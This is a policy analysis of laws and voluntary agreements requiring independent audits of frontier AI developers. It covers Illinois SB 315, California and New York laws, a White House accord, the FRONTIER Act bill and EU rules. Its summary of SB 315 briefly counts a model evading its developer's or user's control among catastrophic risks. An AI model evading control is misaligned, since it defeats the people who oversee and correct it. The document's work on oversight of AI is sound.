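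Somebody therefore has to check the overseer, but an existing body can do this without creating new agencies. The New York Comptroller already had the power to audit city departments, and only needed to re-examine 32 companies that the department had reviewed. If an overseer published how many audits it re-checked, how it chose them and what it found, any state auditor could easily make the same kind of comparison.

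## What do laws and agreements now require, and is it too early for them?

Oversight of auditors matters only if developers commission audits, and few laws require frontier developers to do so. Illinois will be the first US state to require them, from 2028. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and a bill in Congress would go further than the Illinois law or these promises. The EU mostly lets suppliers of high-risk systems assess their own systems. Business groups object that mandates are premature because auditors have no agreed standards and too few people are qualified to do the work. That objection is weaker against Illinois's narrow audit than against the federal bill, which would have assessors judge whether a model's risk is acceptable.

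### Illinois's annual audit

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records. The governor signed it on 6 July. The law requires only "large frontier developers" to commission an audit. Its text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines them as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

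SB 315 covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model would have to contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. An auditor under the law would therefore have no reason to check whether a model marks down older job applicants.

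From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Every year the developer must also hire a third party to audit its compliance with this section of the law, which includes rules on reporting about new models and a ban on misleading statements about risk. The audit need not cover duties in other sections, such as telling the state about a critical incident within 72 hours, although Cooley, a law firm, describes it as covering the whole Act.

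The developer writes much of the criterion it is audited against. The law requires it to describe its danger thresholds but doesn't set any. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that gives a novice measurable help with a biological weapon, and another promises only to consider appropriate safeguards. An auditor could catch the first company breaking its promise but could hardly show that the second had broken its own. A company that wants a clean report therefore has a reason to promise less, much as Facebook could choose what counted as a "timely" decision.

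The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the US, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the established name for accountants' rules on auditing financial statements, which don't explain how to check a test of whether a model has dangerous abilities.

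Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The law doesn't define a financial interest, so shares clearly count but a large consulting contract might not. The ban applies to the audit firm. For individual staff, the law only requires the report to disclose conflicts of interest, so a lead auditor who owned shares in the developer might be able to stay on the job if the report disclosed them. The law has no rotation or cooling-off rule, and the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

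The rules on access are better. The auditor has a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict her from taking notes or copying or keeping documents. These limits protect secrets, but they could leave the auditor without working papers for anyone who later wants to re-check the audit. California's AB 1405, by contrast, requires auditors to keep their evidence for ten years.

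The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess its internal controls in detail and describe the audit's methods. The developer decides what to redact, for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, and must justify each redaction as far as those reasons allow. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the law exempts any unredacted reports the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected the state to hold one occasionally.

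A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or misleads the public about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General can sue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough (AAL-2) audit would cost at least $1 million, the same as the maximum first fine. The law sets no penalty for careless auditors and doesn't create a licence, register or inspection for them.

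### California and New York stop at disclosure

Illinois's SB 315 borrows most of its structure from California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a core template shared by the three laws. All three require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

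According to Cooley, neither California nor New York requires an independent audit of this kind. DLA Piper agrees and calls SB 315 the only AI law in the US that requires a third-party audit, though this overlooks New York City's hiring audits. Capitol News Illinois, however, reported that New York's RAISE Act requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. The law firms are probably right, since they compared the statutes in more detail, and the news report may describe an earlier version of the bill.

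California's SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose to what extent third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but the developer can comply by disclosing that none did. Illinois will require public reports of an outsider's findings on the company, which Californians will also be able to read online.

The earlier laws should also make the first Illinois audits more useful. By 2028, developers will have worked under published frameworks for two years, so auditors will be able to compare developers' conduct with the commitments in those frameworks.

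### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them.

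The accord asks developers for four layers of control. Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess them too. An independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes the problems they find. Large banks organise their risk management in a similar way. The board committee is valuable because managers find it harder to ignore an auditor whose findings also go to independent directors.

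The companies agreed dates for these commitments only in December. Each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have the board committee meet by then. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company finishes the standards she is to audit, and the companies have set no deadline for her to finish.

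Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule favouring accredited assessors, but the objection is sound. A signatory could keep its promise either by letting a team work inside the company for months or by commissioning a two-week review of its policies. Mascellino mentions no duty to publish the findings, so outsiders might never learn which it had done.

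Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). American stockbrokers have such an organisation, but it operates under a federal law, and a federal regulator must approve its rules. Without similar supervision, AI companies would set the criteria for their own audits.

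### The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is a bill and has no legal force unless Congress passes it. Six members of the House of Representatives, three from each party, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It was still before lawmakers in mid-September, when an OpenAI executive endorsed parts of it, according to CBS News's *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

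The bill would require developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years to have a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). (California's SB 813 uses the same name for the auditors in its voluntary scheme.) The verifier would assess the developer continuously and could see unredacted records at any time. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict or suspend the model.

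Verifiers would have to judge something much harder than compliance. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. On the simplest reading, a model passes if:

*B* > *p* × *H*

Here *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *H* the harm it would do. Suppose two verifiers agree that a model will bring $20 billion of benefits and that a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm. A verifier who puts the probability at 1% calculates an expected harm of $10 billion and passes the model, while one who puts it at 3% calculates $30 billion and fails it. Nobody can yet measure such a probability well enough to settle that disagreement. The test also lets benefits to some people offset deaths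 among others, and many human-rights lawyers reject that kind of offsetting in impact assessments.

The bill does much more than SB 315 to oversee the assessors. An official in the Commerce Department would license verifiers, who would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and submit their methods for approval. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a strong reason to examine models carefully, but it might also encourage them to recommend every remedy they can think of to protect their licences.

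The bill would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers for catastrophic risk. Its sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws they have in mind. The federal audits would begin a year after enactment. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027 and it overrode state law at once, the Illinois audits due from January 2028 would not go ahead, and the federal ones would start about six months after that date. State laws on how organisations use AI would survive, so New York City's hiring audits probably would too.

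### Europe's mixture of self-assessment and outside checks

A supplier must carry out a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU. For most uses on the AI Act's high-risk list, including hiring, the supplier does this itself, so the supplier of the city's assistant could declare its own product compliant without involving an outsider.

The main exception on the list is biometrics, such as systems that recognise faces at a distance. A supplier may assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied official European standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a "notified body", an outside assessor designated by a national authority. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the supplier follows the procedure in those laws, which often involves a notified body. Notified bodies must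 be independent of the supplier and its competitors and may not sell them advice. The supplier can still pay them for the assessment, as PIP paid TÜV Rheinland.

General-purpose models have separate rules, and the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Developers who sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models in addition to their own testing. They may skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

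The Code gives more detail on the skills and information security that evaluators need than on the financial ties they may have. Developers include any evaluators' reports in the safety documents they send to the Commission's AI Office, but the public gets at most a summary. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test a released model and publish their findings responsibly. This is close to the safe harbour Longpre and colleagues proposed. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025 but has since signed the White House accord.

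| Regime | Who must be assessed | Against what | By whom | Independence rule | Oversight of the assessor | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Frontier developers with revenues above $500 million | Their own framework and related duties | A competent third party | No financial interest either way; no fee tied to the result | None | Summary and redacted report |
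| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Nobody has to undergo an outside audit | – | – | – | – | The developer's own framework and reports |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six signatories | Their internal controls | External auditor or evaluator | "Independent", without a definition | None | Mascellino mentions none |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large and very large frontier developers | Their own framework; for very large ones, also acceptable risk | Third-party auditor; for very large ones, also a licensed verifier | No financial interest; verifiers independent of the AI industry | Commerce Department licenses verifiers only | Redacted audit report |
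| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers | The Act's requirements | Usually the supplier; a notified body for some biometrics and products | Notified bodies independent of the supplier and its competitors | National authorities | Entry in an EU database for most listed uses |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories with the most capable models | Systemic risks | The developer and, with exceptions, external evaluators | "Independent", with little detail on finances | None; the AI Office supervises developers | Summary where needed |

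### Are audit mandates premature?

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, opposed SB 315 partly because it saw no agreed standards or qualified auditors for the audits the bill required. The California Chamber of Commerce raised the same objection to AB 1405. The objection is serious because a mandate in those conditions could do harm. Companies would have to buy audits from whoever offered them, including new firms with little experience, each using its own criteria. The public might still take a clean report as proof of safety, and auditors whose business relied on a weak method would resist replacing it with a better one.

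European legislators accepted part of this argument. In the AI Act's preamble, they justify self-assessment for most listed uses partly by noting that existing certifiers' experience is in product safety, and they limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase".

Defenders of mandates reply that neither standards nor auditors will appear until somebody needs them. An audit firm has little reason to train specialists for clients it may never have, and experts have little reason to spend years negotiating a standard that nobody has to use. A law that takes effect after a delay gives both a date to work towards.

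The Sarbanes-Oxley Act supports this reply. Passed in 2002, it required auditors to report on listed companies' financial controls, which most companies had never had audited, and told the new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to write standards. The board issued one for these audits in 2004, and the first large companies had to comply later that year. The standard was so expensive to follow that the board replaced it in 2007, but by then companies and auditors had several years of experience to draw on.

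The EU's experience is less encouraging. The AI Act became law in 2024, and European standards bodies were supposed to finish the supporting standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, which was one reason legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems. New York City began enforcing its hiring-audit law about 19 months after it became law. That was enough time for auditors and a formula to emerge, but not for audits to become reliable.

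SB 315 allows almost 18 months but assigns nobody to write an audit standard in that time. The state agency has to set up incident reporting and collect developers' disclosure statements, and the law leaves auditors to find "best practices" for themselves. The legislature could still correct this before 2028 by having the agency adopt minimum requirements for sampling, evidence and the wording of opinions. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would give a named official 180 days to write minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments, which is probably too little time to settle how to measure acceptable risk.

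The shortage of auditors matters less for SB 315 than it would for a law that covered every employer. Suppose ten developers qualify and each audit takes 15 people four months. The audits would need 600 person-months, or a year's work for 50 people. If all ten started in January, they would need 150 people at once. If the developers spread them over the year, which the law doesn't prevent, about 60 would be enough. If a developer still can't find a suitable auditor, Illinois could follow the model in the Code of Practice and let the company publish whom it asked and why the search failed, which would be more honest than a report from an unqualified firm.

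Google and Meta have also weakened their trade group's argument by agreeing to hire external auditors a year before Illinois requires any. A voluntary promise is easier to keep than a legal requirement, since a company can count almost any assessor towards it and pays no fine for breaking it. But the auditors Google and Meta hire this winter will have a year of practice before the first Illinois audits.

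The objection that it is too early doesn't apply well to AB 1405, which regulates the people who sell audits but doesn't require anyone to commission one. California can find out who sells audits, and forbid them from auditing their own work, before a standard is finished.

Whether it is too early to require audits of frontier developers depends on what auditors have to judge. Auditors with access to a company's records can already check whether it ran the tests it promised in its framework, kept the results and described them truthfully. They have no comparable method for deciding whether the remaining risk of a catastrophe is acceptable. Before making that judgement compulsory, legislators could have two teams assess the same developer separately and compare their answers.
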